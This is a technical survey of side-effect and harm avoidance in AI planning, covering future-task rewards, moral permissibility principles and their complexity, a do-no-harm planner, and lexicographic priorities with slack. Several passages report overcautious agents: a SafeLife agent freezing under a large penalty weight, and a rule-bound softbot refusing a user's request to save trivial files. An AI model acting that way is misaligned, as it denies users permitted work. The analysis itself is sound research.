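*F*(*i*) is the probability that task *i* comes next, and each task is to reach one particular state. *V*ᵢ(*s*) is the expected value of γᴺ, where *N* is the number of steps the agent would need to complete task *i* from state *s*. *D*(*s*) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. Krakovna and colleagues gave every state the same probability of being the next task's goal.

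By itself, this reward makes the agent take the diner's sushi, because some future tasks involve uneaten sushi. The team added a second, imaginary agent that follows the inaction baseline from the start. The real agent gets credit for a future task only when both agents have reached it, so *N* becomes the larger of their two step counts. If γ is 0.9, the real agent needs three steps and the imaginary one needs five, the value is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and the real agent gains nothing from needing fewer steps. If the diner has eaten the sushi in the imaginary agent's world, tasks that need the sushi have no value, and the real agent can ignore them. When the outcome of every action is certain, this version gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

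The table shows the average number of side effects per episode, or interferences for sushi. In the coin problems, the agent has to collect two or three coins and can get them faster by pushing boxes into places where nobody can move them again.

| Method | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No auxiliary reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reward for reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
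| Future tasks without baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, learned | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility reward fails once the task requires an irreversible step, such as collecting a coin that then disappears. After that, the agent loses no further reward by jamming the boxes. The exact future-task method avoids this problem but ran out of memory with three coins. The learned version uses a small neural network, trained on samples of ten goal states at a time, to estimate the value of any future task from any state. It can handle the larger problem but still caused side effects, about a third as many as an agent with no auxiliary reward.

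All these methods also need a suitable weight. In SafeLife, a large λ made the agent stop moving. In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues chose β using a hidden performance score that already counted the side effects. A designer who hasn't foreseen the harm wouldn't have such a score. For future tasks, they used the largest β that still let the agent complete its task, which doesn't require one. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) raise the weight during use after each observed violation and lower it after safe actions, so something must still recognise the violations.

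### Options that belong to someone else

Suppose a tall robot tidies a kitchen by putting the cups on a high shelf, where a shorter person can no longer reach them. The robot can take them down again, so relative reachability with γ = 1 gives no penalty. Attainable utility preservation and future tasks have the same weakness, because they measure what the robot itself can still do.

Klassen and colleagues used this case to explain why they count the goals of other agents. Their score detects the harm if the list includes a short person who wants a cup and the model correctly describes what that person can reach. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the same criticism of attainable utility and future tasks. It first limits harm to the people affected, then lets the agent pursue its own objective only within that limit.

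*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a direct penalty on harm to others. Its language-model agents could do one another favours that damaged the work of an absent team. Penalising such favours lowered the rate of harm among the test's "trap" favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5% of favours instead of 77.5%. The researchers had already identified this harm, so the result doesn't show that a general measure would have detected it.

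### Harm that leaves every option open

A robot cleaning a hospital ward at night wakes a patient, who lies awake in pain for an hour and then falls asleep again. By the end of the plan, every fluent has its original value, so the number of changed fluents is zero. The disturbance affects no later plan or goal. If every state stays reachable throughout, relative reachability with γ = 1 also gives no penalty.

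Discounting adds a small penalty while the patient is awake, because some states then take a few more steps to reach. With γ = 0.99, each extra step lowers a state's reachability by at most 0.01. The penalty depends on how long it takes to restore the earlier situation, not on how much the patient suffers.

Attainable utility preservation has a similar limit, because it penalises a quickly reversible change only lightly, however bad the change is while it lasts. Turner and colleagues proved that if an agent can move between two states in one step each way, the reward it can attain under any auxiliary function with rewards between 0 and 1 differs by at most 1 between those states. For comparison, the largest possible difference between any two states is about 33 with the γ of 0.97 used in SafeLife.

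The rule dont-disturb(asleep(*patient*)) would catch this harm at the first step, but someone would have to think of the rule first.

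## Harm judged by what the plan caused

Suppose a softbot tidies a disk overnight, and in the morning `paper.tex` is gone. Comparing the disk before and after reveals the loss but not its cause. The softbot may have deleted the file, or a scheduled job that would have run anyway may have done so. Distinguishing these cases requires a *counterfactual* comparison with what would have happened without the plan, like the inaction baseline for side effects.

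A thorough test has to consider leaving out parts of the plan, because one extra simulation that leaves out the whole plan isn't always enough. Suppose Gore's `.plan` file is open to every reader at the start, and the softbot closes it and later opens it again. The file ends up open with or without the plan, but if the softbot had skipped only the second step, the file would have stayed closed. A plan with *n* actions has 2ⁿ *sub-plans*, one for each selection of actions the agent might have carried out, from none to all.

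### Six principles and a trolley

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, worked out how much computation it takes to judge a finished plan by several ethical principles. Their model adds to classical planning events that happen at fixed times without the agent, and numbers that represent moral value. The designer assigns a number to every action and every fact, negative if it is bad and positive if it is good. An action's number doesn't have to match those of its effects, so a designer can mark lying as bad even when a lie has good effects. The value of a state is the sum of the values of its facts.

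They defined six principles:

- **Forbidden acts** (deontology): no action in the plan has a negative value.
- **Do no harm:** every bad fact in the final state would still hold if the agent had skipped any selection of its actions.
- **No harm as a means:** no bad fact in the final state helped to bring about part of the goal.
- **Double effect:** the plan contains no forbidden act and uses no harm as a means, the goal includes something good and nothing bad, and the final state has a positive value.
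- **Utilitarian:** no reachable state has a higher value than the final state.
- **Asimovian:** for every bad fact in the final state, no other plan would have avoided it.

They illustrated these with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. The survival of the five is worth 5 and their death −5, the survival of the one is worth 1 and his death −1, and pulling the lever is worth 0. The final state is worth 5 − 1 = 4 if the bystander pulls the lever and 1 − 5 = −4 otherwise.

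| Principle | What the check compares the plan with | Pull the lever? | Do nothing? | Cost of checking a finished plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden acts | Nothing outside the plan | Allowed | Allowed | Polynomial |
| Do no harm | All its sub-plans | Forbidden | Allowed | co-NP-complete |
| No harm as a means | The same plan with some harmful effects removed | Allowed | Allowed | co-NP-complete |
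| Double effect | As for no harm as a means | Allowed | Forbidden | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarian | All reachable states | Allowed | Forbidden | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimovian | All other plans | Forbidden | Forbidden | PSPACE-complete |

How hard it is to check a plan depends on what it must be compared with. Checking for forbidden acts only requires reading one number per action. Each sub-plan is quick to simulate because it is no longer than the full plan, but there are exponentially many of them. The utilitarian and Asimovian principles require comparing the plan with everything the agent could have done instead, including plans exponentially longer than the one it chose.

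Lindner and colleagues showed that the utilitarian check is as hard as planning. Their proof turns any planning problem into such a check by adding one action that earns a point immediately and another that earns a second point but can run only when the original goal holds. A plan that earns only the first point is optimal exactly when the original problem has no solution.

### Telling a means from a side effect

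According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the doctrine holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of a good result, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that result. In a second version of the trolley problem, the harm is a means, because the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley.

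The program tests whether a harm was a means by keeping the plan's actions, deleting the harmful effect from some of them, and checking whether the plan still reaches the goal. If the push didn't leave the man dead on the track, the trolley would go on to kill the five, so his death is a means. The death on the side track doesn't help save the five, so it counts as a side effect. Double effect forbids the push both because the man's death is a means and because Lindner and colleagues gave pushing a value of −1.

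A plan may produce the same effect several times, and it isn't obvious which occurrences the program should delete. Suppose an agent switches on a lamp and lights a candle to make an object visible. Deleting "the room is lit" from only one action changes nothing, because the other still lights the room. Deleting every occurrence can fail too. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, removing both presses leaves the lamp in the same final state, while removing one changes it. The definition therefore covers every selection of occurrences, which makes the check as hard as the one for do no harm.

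Lindner and colleagues constructed a plan that passes the ban on all harm but fails the ban on harm as a means, which one might expect to be more lenient. In their example, an action makes two facts true, *p* and a harmful fact *h*. A later event achieves the goal if *p* and *h* are both true or both false, and makes *h* true in any case. The agent can't prevent *h* by skipping the action, so the plan passes the ban on all harm. But if the action had made only *p* true, the event wouldn't have achieved the goal, so the harm counts as a means.

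### Why checking for avoidable harm is hard

Deciding whether a plan complies with "do no harm" is in co-NP, because a program can quickly confirm a violation when given the list of actions to skip. It simulates the plan without those actions and checks whether the harm disappears. No comparably short proof is known for a plan that complies, since the claim covers all 2ⁿ sub-plans of a plan with n actions.

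To show that it is also co-NP-complete, Lindner and colleagues encoded logical formulas as plans. Take the formula with two clauses, (*a* or *b*) and (not *a* or not *b*). At the start, *a* and *b* are false and a harmful fact is true. The plan has six actions:

1. `set-a` makes *a* true.
2. `set-b` makes *b* true.
3. `check-1` records that the first clause holds, if it does.
4. `check-2` does the same for the second clause.
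5. `rescue` ends the harm if both checks recorded success.
6. `relapse` brings the harm back.

The full plan ends with the harm in place. Skipping `relapse` alone doesn't help, because *a* and *b* are then both true, so the second clause fails and `rescue` does nothing. The agent has to skip `relapse` and exactly one of `set-a` and `set-b`. Only two of the 64 sub-plans avoid the harm, and they correspond to the two ways of satisfying the formula. Testing only the sub-plans that skip a single action, or the one that skips every action, would find neither.

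The same construction works for any formula. With *n* variables and *m* clauses, the plan has *n* + *m* + 2 actions, and some sub-plan avoids the harm exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Suppose we add the clauses (*a* or not *b*) and (not *a* or *b*) to the example. No values satisfy all four clauses, so none of the 256 sub-plans avoids the harm, and the plan complies with the principle. A fast method for certifying plans would therefore also be a fast method for recognising unsatisfiable formulas. (In the published proof, the rescuing action produces the harm instead of ending it. This looks like a misprint, since the argument works only the other way round.)

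The check is easy in two common situations. If the final state contains no bad facts, the plan passes immediately. If doing nothing would have avoided one of the bad facts, the plan fails after a single simulation. The check is hard when a plan ends with a harm the agent may not have caused.

### Searching for plans that do no harm

Benninger (*Moral Planning*, 2018) built a planner that searches for plans satisfying the do-no-harm principle. He started from A*, a standard search method that extends the partial plan with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. To this sum he added a weighted count of the harms the partial plan has caused. To compute the count exactly, the planner simulates every sub-plan to find the one that avoids the most bad facts in the current state. The planner can't discard every partial plan that has caused harm, because the principle allows harm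 that a later action repairs.

Benninger also tried two versions that need less computation. One counts all bad facts in the current state, whoever caused them. The other searches without guidance about harm. Both run the exact check on every plan that reaches the goal and continue searching if the plan fails.

The test problems came from Sokoban, a game where the player pushes crates onto marked squares. Benninger added a cat, which dies if the player or a crate moves onto its square, and a train, which crashes if a crate is on the track when it passes. The table gives search times in seconds when the planner used a standard estimate of the remaining cost.

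| Puzzle | Steps without the rule | Steps with the rule | Ordinary A* | Exact count at every state | Count of all bad facts | Check at the goal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 0.006 | 0.43 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 0.001 | 0.77 | 0.039 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 5 | 22 | 0.003 | over 3,600 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 5 | 22 | 0.003 | over 3,600 | 775 | 809 |

Puzzle 4 is puzzle 3 with a train crash that the player can't prevent. The harmless plan has 22 steps in both, but finding it took over a thousand times as long in puzzle 4. In puzzle 3, the final state contains nothing bad, so the planner doesn't need to examine any sub-plans. In puzzle 4, the planner spends most of its computation showing that the agent didn't cause the crash, because it has to establish that none of the 2²² sub-plans, about 4.2 million, would have prevented it.

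Rejecting bad plans took little time by comparison. In puzzle 4, the version that checks only at the goal considered 5,619 plans that reached the goal. All but the last had caused a harm such as the cat's death, and the planner usually discovered this with its first simulation, in which the player does nothing. The exact count at every state is much slower because many partial plans have caused no harm, and the planner must check all their sub-plans to confirm this. Even a search that never took a wrong turn would require about 8.4 million simulations in puzzle 4.

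The experiments used four small puzzles, so they provide little evidence about typical problems. They also showed that the verdict can depend on how the designer describes the actions. Fast Downward, the planning system that Benninger modified, turns "move right" into a separate action for each square, such as "move from square 1 to square 2". If a sub-plan skips the first move, the player is on the wrong square for the second, so the simulation skips that move too, along with every later move that depends on it. A sub-plan that would have prevented the harm can therefore stop partway, and the planner may approve a plan that breaks the rule.

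Benninger corrected this by writing a general "move right" action whose effect depends on where the player is. On a small example, the planner then gave the right verdict, but preparing the problem took 32.9 seconds instead of 0.07, so he ran the experiments with the original descriptions.

He suggested that forbidding temporary harm as well would speed up the search, because the planner could then discard a partial plan as soon as it caused avoidable harm. Dont-disturb constraints already let a planner do this without simulating any sub-plans.

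### Where the two rules against harm disagree

Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb rule and do no harm differ in two kinds of case. Dont-disturb lets the softbot close and reopen Gore's `.plan` file, but do no harm forbids it. The robot that wakes a hospital patient violates a dont-disturb constraint, but it satisfies do no harm if the patient is asleep again when the plan ends.

Lindner and colleagues proposed handling temporary harm by adding a fact that becomes true when the harm occurs and stays true permanently. The final state then includes "the robot's round woke the patient", which the robot could have avoided by skipping the noisy step. As with a dont-disturb constraint, the designer has to foresee the harm.

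### Harm through inaction

An agent that never acts satisfies every dont-disturb constraint and never violates "do no harm". Asimov's law is stricter because it also forbids a robot to allow harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni called an agent with this added duty *vigilant*, but neither of their constraints creates the duty, since both limit only what the agent's plan does to the world.

The Asimovian principle makes the duty to prevent harm precise by forbidding any plan that ends with a bad fact the agent could have made false. It implies the do-no-harm principle, because skipping some of a plan's actions amounts to following another plan. To check a plan, a program uses a planner to test whether the agent could have made each bad fact in the final state false. Lindner and colleagues proved that this check is PSPACE-complete by treating "the goal has not been reached" as a harm. If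 the goal doesn't already hold, doing nothing then complies with the principle exactly when no plan can reach it.

The principle can leave an agent with no permissible option, as in the trolley problem. If the bystander pulls the lever, one person dies whom another plan would have saved, and if not, five do. The principle applies to each harm separately, so it forbids both choices even though no plan saves all six people. Unlike dont-disturb constraints, duties to prevent harm can therefore conflict even when each is reasonable by itself. A designer who wants the agent to prevent as much harm as possible has to specify how harms compare, which turns the principle into a form of optimisation.

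The amount of work is also hard to limit. A softbot that looks after one user's files under dont-disturb constraints tests only its own actions. A vigilant softbot on a shared network would have to predict what every user and program is about to do and search for a plan to save each file at risk, even when it had no orders.

Another difficulty arises when people choose the harm themselves. If a user deletes the only copy of a draft, a vigilant softbot with the backup rule would try to stop the deletion or secretly keep a copy, even though the user may have wanted the draft gone. Answering Weld and Etzioni's fourth question, about when an agent should stop people from hurting themselves, requires an account of who may decide what, which a list of bad facts doesn't provide.

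### When the harm would have happened anyway

Suppose the softbot deletes the only copy of `paper.tex` at five o'clock, and a scheduled job would have deleted it at six. The file is gone at the end of every sub-plan, including the empty one, so the softbot passes the "do no harm" test. Yet most people would say the softbot destroyed the file. Philosophers call this *pre-emption*, where one cause acts first and prevents another from producing the same result.

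The same problem affects other definitions based on a simple comparison of outcomes. Richens, Beard and Thompson proposed in 2022 to measure harm by how much worse off a person is than they would have been under a default action, given what actually happened. If the default is to do nothing, the user would have lost the file at six instead of five, so the basic measure of harm is zero unless the extra hour has some value.

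Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's 2022 definition uses a more elaborate notion of causation, which builds on work by Halpern and Judea Pearl. It lets us hold some facts fixed at their actual values while imagining that the agent had acted differently. In this case, the scheduled job actually deleted nothing. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the softbot's deletion, the file survives, so the softbot's deletion caused the loss.

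Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, causing an outcome harms a person only if the outcome is worse than both the default level of well-being the person could expect and the outcome with which it is contrasted. Someone who doesn't receive an expensive present normally isn't harmed, because their outcome is worse than it might have been but no worse than the default. Both this definition and that of Richens and colleagues therefore depend heavily on the choice of default, though Richens and colleagues apply it to actions and Beckers and colleagues to outcomes. In 2023, Beckers and colleagues extended their definition to measure how much harm was caused, not just whether there was any.

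Holding facts fixed makes the check harder, because there are 2ⁿ ways to choose which of *n* candidate facts to hold. Under Halpern's 2015 version of the definition, deciding whether a single event caused an outcome is NP-complete. A short proof of a "yes" gives the facts to hold fixed and the alternative action. When several events together may form a cause, one must also show that no smaller group of them would be enough, which is a problem in co-NP.

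These results concern one event in a history that is already known. To avoid causing harm in this sense, a planner would have to apply the test to the plans it considers, and the number of plans is itself exponential. For the file, a designer can get the same verdict with less computation by adding a permanent fact of the kind Lindner and colleagues suggested, such as "the softbot deleted the only copy". The softbot could have avoided this fact by skipping its deletion, so do no harm forbids the plan. The designer has then decided in advance that this kind of deletion always counts as causing harm.

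### Why analyses of rule-based ethics disagree

Published results conflict on whether applying rules takes less computation than weighing consequences. Stenseke and Balkenius report in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* that Carson Reynolds found in 2005 that both approaches need exponential time in the worst case. Lindner and colleagues found that checking rules takes linear time and that the utilitarian check is PSPACE-complete.

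The difference probably comes from the questions the researchers asked. In the model of Lindner and colleagues, every action already has a number that shows whether it is forbidden, so a program can check a plan of 100 actions by reading 100 numbers. The check doesn't include deciding which actions should have a negative number. If the rule is "never perform an action that causes avoidable harm", the program must first find out which actions cause it, and the check becomes as hard as the one for "do no harm".

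The result also applies only to a finished plan. A planner can look for a plan without forbidden acts by removing those acts from its list and searching as usual, but that search is still PSPACE-complete.

How compactly the input describes the problem matters just as much. Suppose a rulebook has an entry for every state that gives the action to take there. Looking up an entry is quick, but the problem with 20 files could need trillions of entries. Reading or writing the whole book takes time that is exponential in the number of fluents but linear in the length of the book.

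The complexity of evaluating consequences also depends on the form of the input. If the input lists every state, its value and the actions that connect it to others, a program can follow the connections to find every reachable state and pick the best one in time polynomial in the length of the list. The utilitarian check is PSPACE-complete because Lindner and colleagues measure the input by its short description in fluents and actions.

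The results may also disagree less than the names of the complexity classes suggest. PSPACE lies inside EXPTIME, so a utilitarian check that takes exponential time is consistent with both results. A proof that some method takes exponential time doesn't show that every method does. The two results on rules would contradict each other only if they concerned the same question and Reynolds had shown that no faster method exists.

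An experiment by Stenseke and Balkenius illustrates how the computation a rule requires can move from one stage to another. They simulated ten situations, each with several possible actions. Each action had a value between −40 and 40, which the agent did not know at first. One algorithm tried every action in a situation, then compared all the recorded values each time the situation came up again. Another also tried every action, but stored the best one as a rule such as "in this situation, do that". Over 300 decisions, both settled on the best actions, but the one with rules used about a twentieth as much computation.

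The agent saved work only when situations repeated, because it still had to try every action before it could write a rule. It tried the actions by carrying them out, which is acceptable only if none of them does serious damage. A planner that predicts the results instead avoids this danger, but it needs computation to make the predictions.

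## The cost of weighing harm against goals, and cheaper compromises

Suppose the softbot has to free 50 GB of disk space tonight, and the backup rule protects every file. It could delete either `film` or `cache`, a file of preview images that the user would hardly miss. Either deletion would free enough space, but neither file has a copy. The softbot could also compress the user's mail, which would then have to stay compressed, or copy `film` to a slow tape drive before deleting it. The table gives each plan a score in points, where lower is better and one point is worth a minute of the softbot's time.

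| Plan | Minutes | Lost files | Mess | Goal missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete `cache` | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Compress the mail | 12 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 22 |
| Archive `film`, then delete it | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Delete `film` | 1 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 91 |

An agent that weighs everything deletes `cache`, but an agent with the backup rule can't, because the rule protects preview images as strictly as the film. Weld and Etzioni knew that constraints are less expressive than utility functions, but accepted this because they expected constraints to reduce the computation needed for planning.

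### The argument against utility functions

Weld and Etzioni considered several ways to give an agent a theory of harm. They rejected proving each action harmless in a temporal logic as intractable. They also rejected simple reactive agents with carefully engineered behaviour, because every new goal and every user's idea of harm would require new engineering. Their argument against utility functions has three premises:

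1. In many cases, a utility function turns the search for some acceptable plan into a search for the best one.
2. In the worst case, the agent may have to examine all plans to find out which is best.
3. A satisficing planner can stop at any plan that meets its constraints and reaches its goal, and constraints are easier to build into standard planning algorithms.

The first premise combines two separate choices: how to describe harm and when to stop searching. A planner with a utility function can also satisfice, for instance by accepting any plan that loses at most 30 points. In the example, it would then return either the plan that deletes `cache` or the one that compresses the mail.

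The second premise is true, but a satisficing planner can face the same problem. If no plan meets the constraints, the planner may have to rule out every possibility before reporting failure. *Time and Space Bounds for Planning* confirms that finding any plan, finding a shortest plan and finding a minimum-cost plan are all PSPACE-complete.

Helmert and Röger give a short proof that a cost limit does not change the complexity class of planning. A program needs only a little more memory to track how much of the limit remains. Conversely, a planner that handles cost limits can also decide whether any plan exists. With *n* fluents, a plan never needs more than 2ⁿ − 1 steps, so a limit of that number times the highest action cost allows every plan without loops.

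So the worst case over all planning problems gives no reason to prefer constraints. The argument has to rest on particular kinds of problem.

### Where the best plan is harder to find

Blocksworld is a standard test domain in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks on a table, moving one block at a time. A planner can easily find some plan by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up, which takes at most 2*m* moves for *m* blocks. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) proved that finding a shortest plan is NP-hard.

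One of their examples has two stacks, *a* on *b* on *c*, and *d* on *e*. The goal is to have *a* on *e* on *b*, and *d* on *c*. Clearing everything onto the table first takes six moves. A planner can do it in five by moving *a* and then *b* to the table, then putting *d* directly on *c*, *e* on *b* and *a* on *e*, so that only *a* is set aside temporarily. When blocks obstruct each other, the planner must temporarily move at least one of them out of the way. A single move can clear several obstructions, and choosing the smallest set of such moves is the hard part.

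Deliveries have the same structure. In the Logistics domain, trucks and aeroplanes carry packages. Helmert (2001) proved in *On the Complexity of Planning in Transportation Domains* that finding a shortest plan in this domain is NP-hard even with a single truck. Suppose packages have to go from A to B, from B to A, from B to C and from C to B. A truck that stops at B, A, C and B again delivers them all in four stops. If it visits B only once, it needs five. The planner has to find the smallest set of places to visit twice.

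Precautions against harm can create this kind of problem too. Suppose each of several tapes has room for certain files, and the softbot must mount a tape before copying to it. Protecting every file is easy if the softbot mounts every tape, but finding the fewest tapes it could mount is the set-cover problem, whose yes-or-no form is NP-complete. Bylander found the same contrast between finding any plan and finding a shortest one, even when each action only requires one fluent to be true and makes one fluent true. If actions may also require a fluent to be false or make one false, even finding any plan is NP-hard. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues report in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS_1^1* (2026) that nobody yet knows whether that problem is in NP.

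These results support Weld and Etzioni, but other domains count against the third premise, because hard constraints can remove the advantage of satisficing:

| Domain | Finding some plan | Finding a shortest plan |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper (a robot carries balls between rooms) | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Blocksworld | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Logistics | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Elevator without special passengers | Polynomial | NP-hard |
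| Elevator with access rules | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Mystery (deliveries with limited fuel) | NP-hard | NP-hard |

In the full elevator domain, some passengers may not visit certain floors, some need an attendant and some have priority. A safety-minded designer might write rules like these, and they make it NP-complete to decide whether any plan exists. A fuel limit has the same effect in delivery problems. Helmert also observed that these harder domains are exactly the competition domains in which planners based on local search ran into dead ends without recognising them.

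Optimal planning is also harder in practice. In the tests by Steinmetz and colleagues, plain pruning solved about 40% more problems when any safe plan would do than when it had to find an optimal one. Helmert expected no optimal planner to match the speed of local search in domains such as Logistics. But NP-hardness doesn't rule out good results on actual problems. In *Optimal Solutions to Large Logistics Planning Domain Problems*, Paul, Röger and colleagues find optimal plans for large Logistics problems by using facts about the domain, such as a limit on how many vehicles an optimal plan needs.

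### The cost of obtaining the utilities

Somebody also has to supply the numbers, although a ranking of the outcomes is enough when each plan's outcome is certain and only the outcome matters. The disk example has four facts: whether the space is free, whether `film` survives, whether `cache` survives and whether the mail is uncompressed. They give 16 possible outcomes, which a user could rank in about 21 trillion ways. Comparing two outcomes is guaranteed to rule out at most half of the remaining rankings, so a complete ranking takes at least 45 comparisons in the worst case. With 20 facts, there are about a million outcomes, and the minimum rises to about 19.5 million comparisons.

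The usual remedy is to assume that the facts contribute independently, so that the value of an outcome is the sum of the values of its facts. The user then gives one number for each fact, such as how many minutes of work it would be worth to save `film`. Twenty facts require 20 numbers, while a list of constraints for the same facts requires 20 yes-or-no answers, which are easier to give.

Independence fails for backups. If `film` is on both disk and tape, losing one copy does little harm, but losing both does 90 points of harm, and two small numbers can't add up to 90. The designer can instead treat the two copies as a group and ask the user for the value of each combination, which takes three numbers if having both copies is the reference point. Ten such pairs need 30 numbers, and a group of *k* facts needs 2ᵏ − 1. Generalised additive networks are based on this idea. They are one of two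 compact representations mentioned in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015).

The other representation, conditional preference networks, uses statements such as "if `film` is on tape, I would rather have the disk space". If each of 20 facts depends on at most two others, 80 such statements are enough. They don't measure how strong a preference is, and they may leave many pairs of outcomes unranked. Goldsmith and colleagues proved in 2008 that deciding whether the statements rank one outcome above another can be PSPACE-complete. Reducing the user's effort can therefore increase the planner's computation.

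A planner could avoid needing weights by listing every plan that no other plan beats on all counts and letting the user choose. All five plans in the disk example would be on the list. But the list can be exponentially long. Suppose 20 files take 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on minutes to archive, and deleting a file loses as many points as archiving it takes minutes. Each of the roughly one million ways to divide the files between archiving and deleting then gives a different balance of time and loss, and none beats another. Wray and colleagues give the large number of such plans as a reason choosing weights is often too onerous in practice.

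### Safety, then the goal, then tidiness

Weld and Etzioni compromise by fixing an order of priority. The planner first excludes any plan that breaks a dont-disturb constraint, then requires that the remaining plans achieve the goal, and only then considers tidiness.

In the disk example, the backup rule forbids deleting either file without a copy. Of the two remaining plans that reach the goal, archiving `film` is the tidy one. It costs 40 points, 35 more than deleting `cache`. The two-phase planner may not find that plan, because its first phase may choose to compress the mail, which the softbot can't uncompress without using up the space again.

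This order requires no numbers from the user, and the planner needs only the `violation` test and an ordinary search. It also protects `film` however much the user values disk space. But the planner can't distinguish a trivial loss from a serious one. If the tape drive is broken and the mail is already compressed, the softbot refuses the request and forgoes 50 points to save preview images worth 3.

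A designer could exempt `cache` from the backup rule, which would fix this case without any weighing. But the exemption would also let the softbot delete `cache` to save a minute when another plan would have kept everything.

### Priority with slack

The 1994 order resembles a lexicographic priority, in which a lower aim counts only among options that are equally good on every higher aim. Wray and colleagues objected that such orders can be too rigid, since they rule out taking even a minimal risk for a large saving in cost. They proposed *slack*, an amount by which the agent may fall short of the best possible result on a higher aim to do better on a lower one.

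Suppose the softbot must reach its goal while minimising lost files first, then mess, then time. Without slack, it archives `film`. With a slack of 3 points on lost files, deleting `cache` is also acceptable on the first aim. Compressing the mail is ruled out by its mess, and deleting `cache` is the quicker of the two remaining plans, so the softbot chooses it. A softbot that weighs everything would choose the same plan.

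Too much slack has the opposite effect. A slack of 90 also allows the softbot to delete `film`, which it prefers to deleting `cache` because deleting `film` takes one minute less. Slack limits how much the agent may lose but doesn't require a comparable gain. The limit also applies to each order separately, so an agent with a slack of 3 could lose 90 points' worth of files over 30 orders.

Wray and colleagues apply slack to individual actions. For aim *i*, let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and then acting as well as possible for that aim. The actions that remain for the next aim are:

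*A*ᵢ₊₁(*s*) = { *a* in *A*ᵢ(*s*) : max *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a′*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) ≤ ηᵢ }

The maximum is over all actions *a′* in *A*ᵢ(*s*), and ηᵢ is the slack for a single action. If the agent uses all of this slack at every step, the total loss is at most ηᵢ + γηᵢ + γ²ηᵢ + …, which equals ηᵢ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Setting ηᵢ = (1 − γ)δᵢ therefore keeps the total loss to at most δᵢ.

This guarantee is conservative. With γ = 0.9 and a total slack of 5, each action may lose only 0.5 points, so the softbot can't delete `cache`, even though the loss of 3 points is within the total. Deleting it would require a total slack of 30. Wray and colleagues note that a designer can relax the bound in practice. The planner could also track how much slack the agent has used. If slack is counted in whole points, a total of 5 multiplies the number of states by up to six.

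The method needs nearly the same amount of computation as ordinary optimisation. The planner finds the best value for the first aim, then the best value for the second among the remaining options, and so on, so three aims require three searches for an optimum instead of one. The user has fewer questions to answer, because the method needs only an order for the aims and the amounts of slack.

It can also choose plans that no weighted sum would choose, which Wray and colleagues regard as a limitation of weighted sums. Suppose the softbot can only archive `film` (40 minutes, no loss), delete it (1 minute, a loss of 90) or reduce its quality (35 minutes, a loss of 20). With a slack of 20, the softbot reduces the quality. Reducing the quality beats archiving only if a point of loss is worth less than 0.25 minutes, and it beats deletion only if a point is worth more than about 0.49 minutes, so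 no fixed exchange rate between minutes and points justifies the choice. Here the extra flexibility looks like a defect, since the softbot damages the film to save five minutes.

The order of the aims matters at least as much as the slack. In 2020, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein used this framework for side effects, but ranked the agent's task above avoiding them. The slack is then how much worse the agent may do on its task to avoid harm. In the disk example, the quickest plan takes 1 minute. With a slack of 5 minutes, the softbot can delete either `film` or `cache`, and it deletes `cache`. If `cache` doesn't exist, it deletes `film`, because compressing the mail would take 11 minutes longer than the quickest plan. This ordering limits how much worse the agent does on its task, but not how much harm it causes.

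### Priorities that change with the situation

Wray and colleagues also let the order of objectives depend on the state. In their example, a partly autonomous car puts travel time first unless the driver is tired, in which case it puts roads it can drive by itself first.

Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, found that combining such orders can leave an agent stuck in a loop. Suppose a softbot has to produce a report, and puts free space first when the disk is nearly full and tidiness first when it isn't. It compresses the mail to free space. Tidiness now comes first, so it uncompresses the mail, and the disk is nearly full again. Each decision follows the order for its own situation, but the softbot never starts the report.

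Their algorithm computes a separate policy for each situation and combines them. It then checks whether the agent can reach the goal from every state. If it can't, the algorithm recomputes the policy for the lowest-priority situation involved, keeping the decisions for higher-priority situations fixed. If the problem persists, it also recomputes the policy for the next situation up, and in the worst case it recomputes them all. Rustagi and colleagues guarantee that the algorithm finds a policy without such loops whenever one exists. However, the designer must also rank the situations, and the method works through a list of states that doubles with each added fluent.

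A strict order can also have unintended consequences. In their driving example, a car in a construction zone puts avoiding uneven surfaces first, pedestrian safety second and speed third. Taken literally, this order means the car should accept any risk to pedestrians to avoid a single bump. A designer who noticed the problem could reduce it with a hard constraint on pedestrian safety or a little slack on the uneven surfaces.

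### A budget for the plan

*Oversubscription planning* suits agents that lack the resources to achieve all their goals, such as a planetary rover with limited energy. Each goal has a value, each action uses part of a budget, and the planner searches for the most valuable set of goals it can achieve within that budget.

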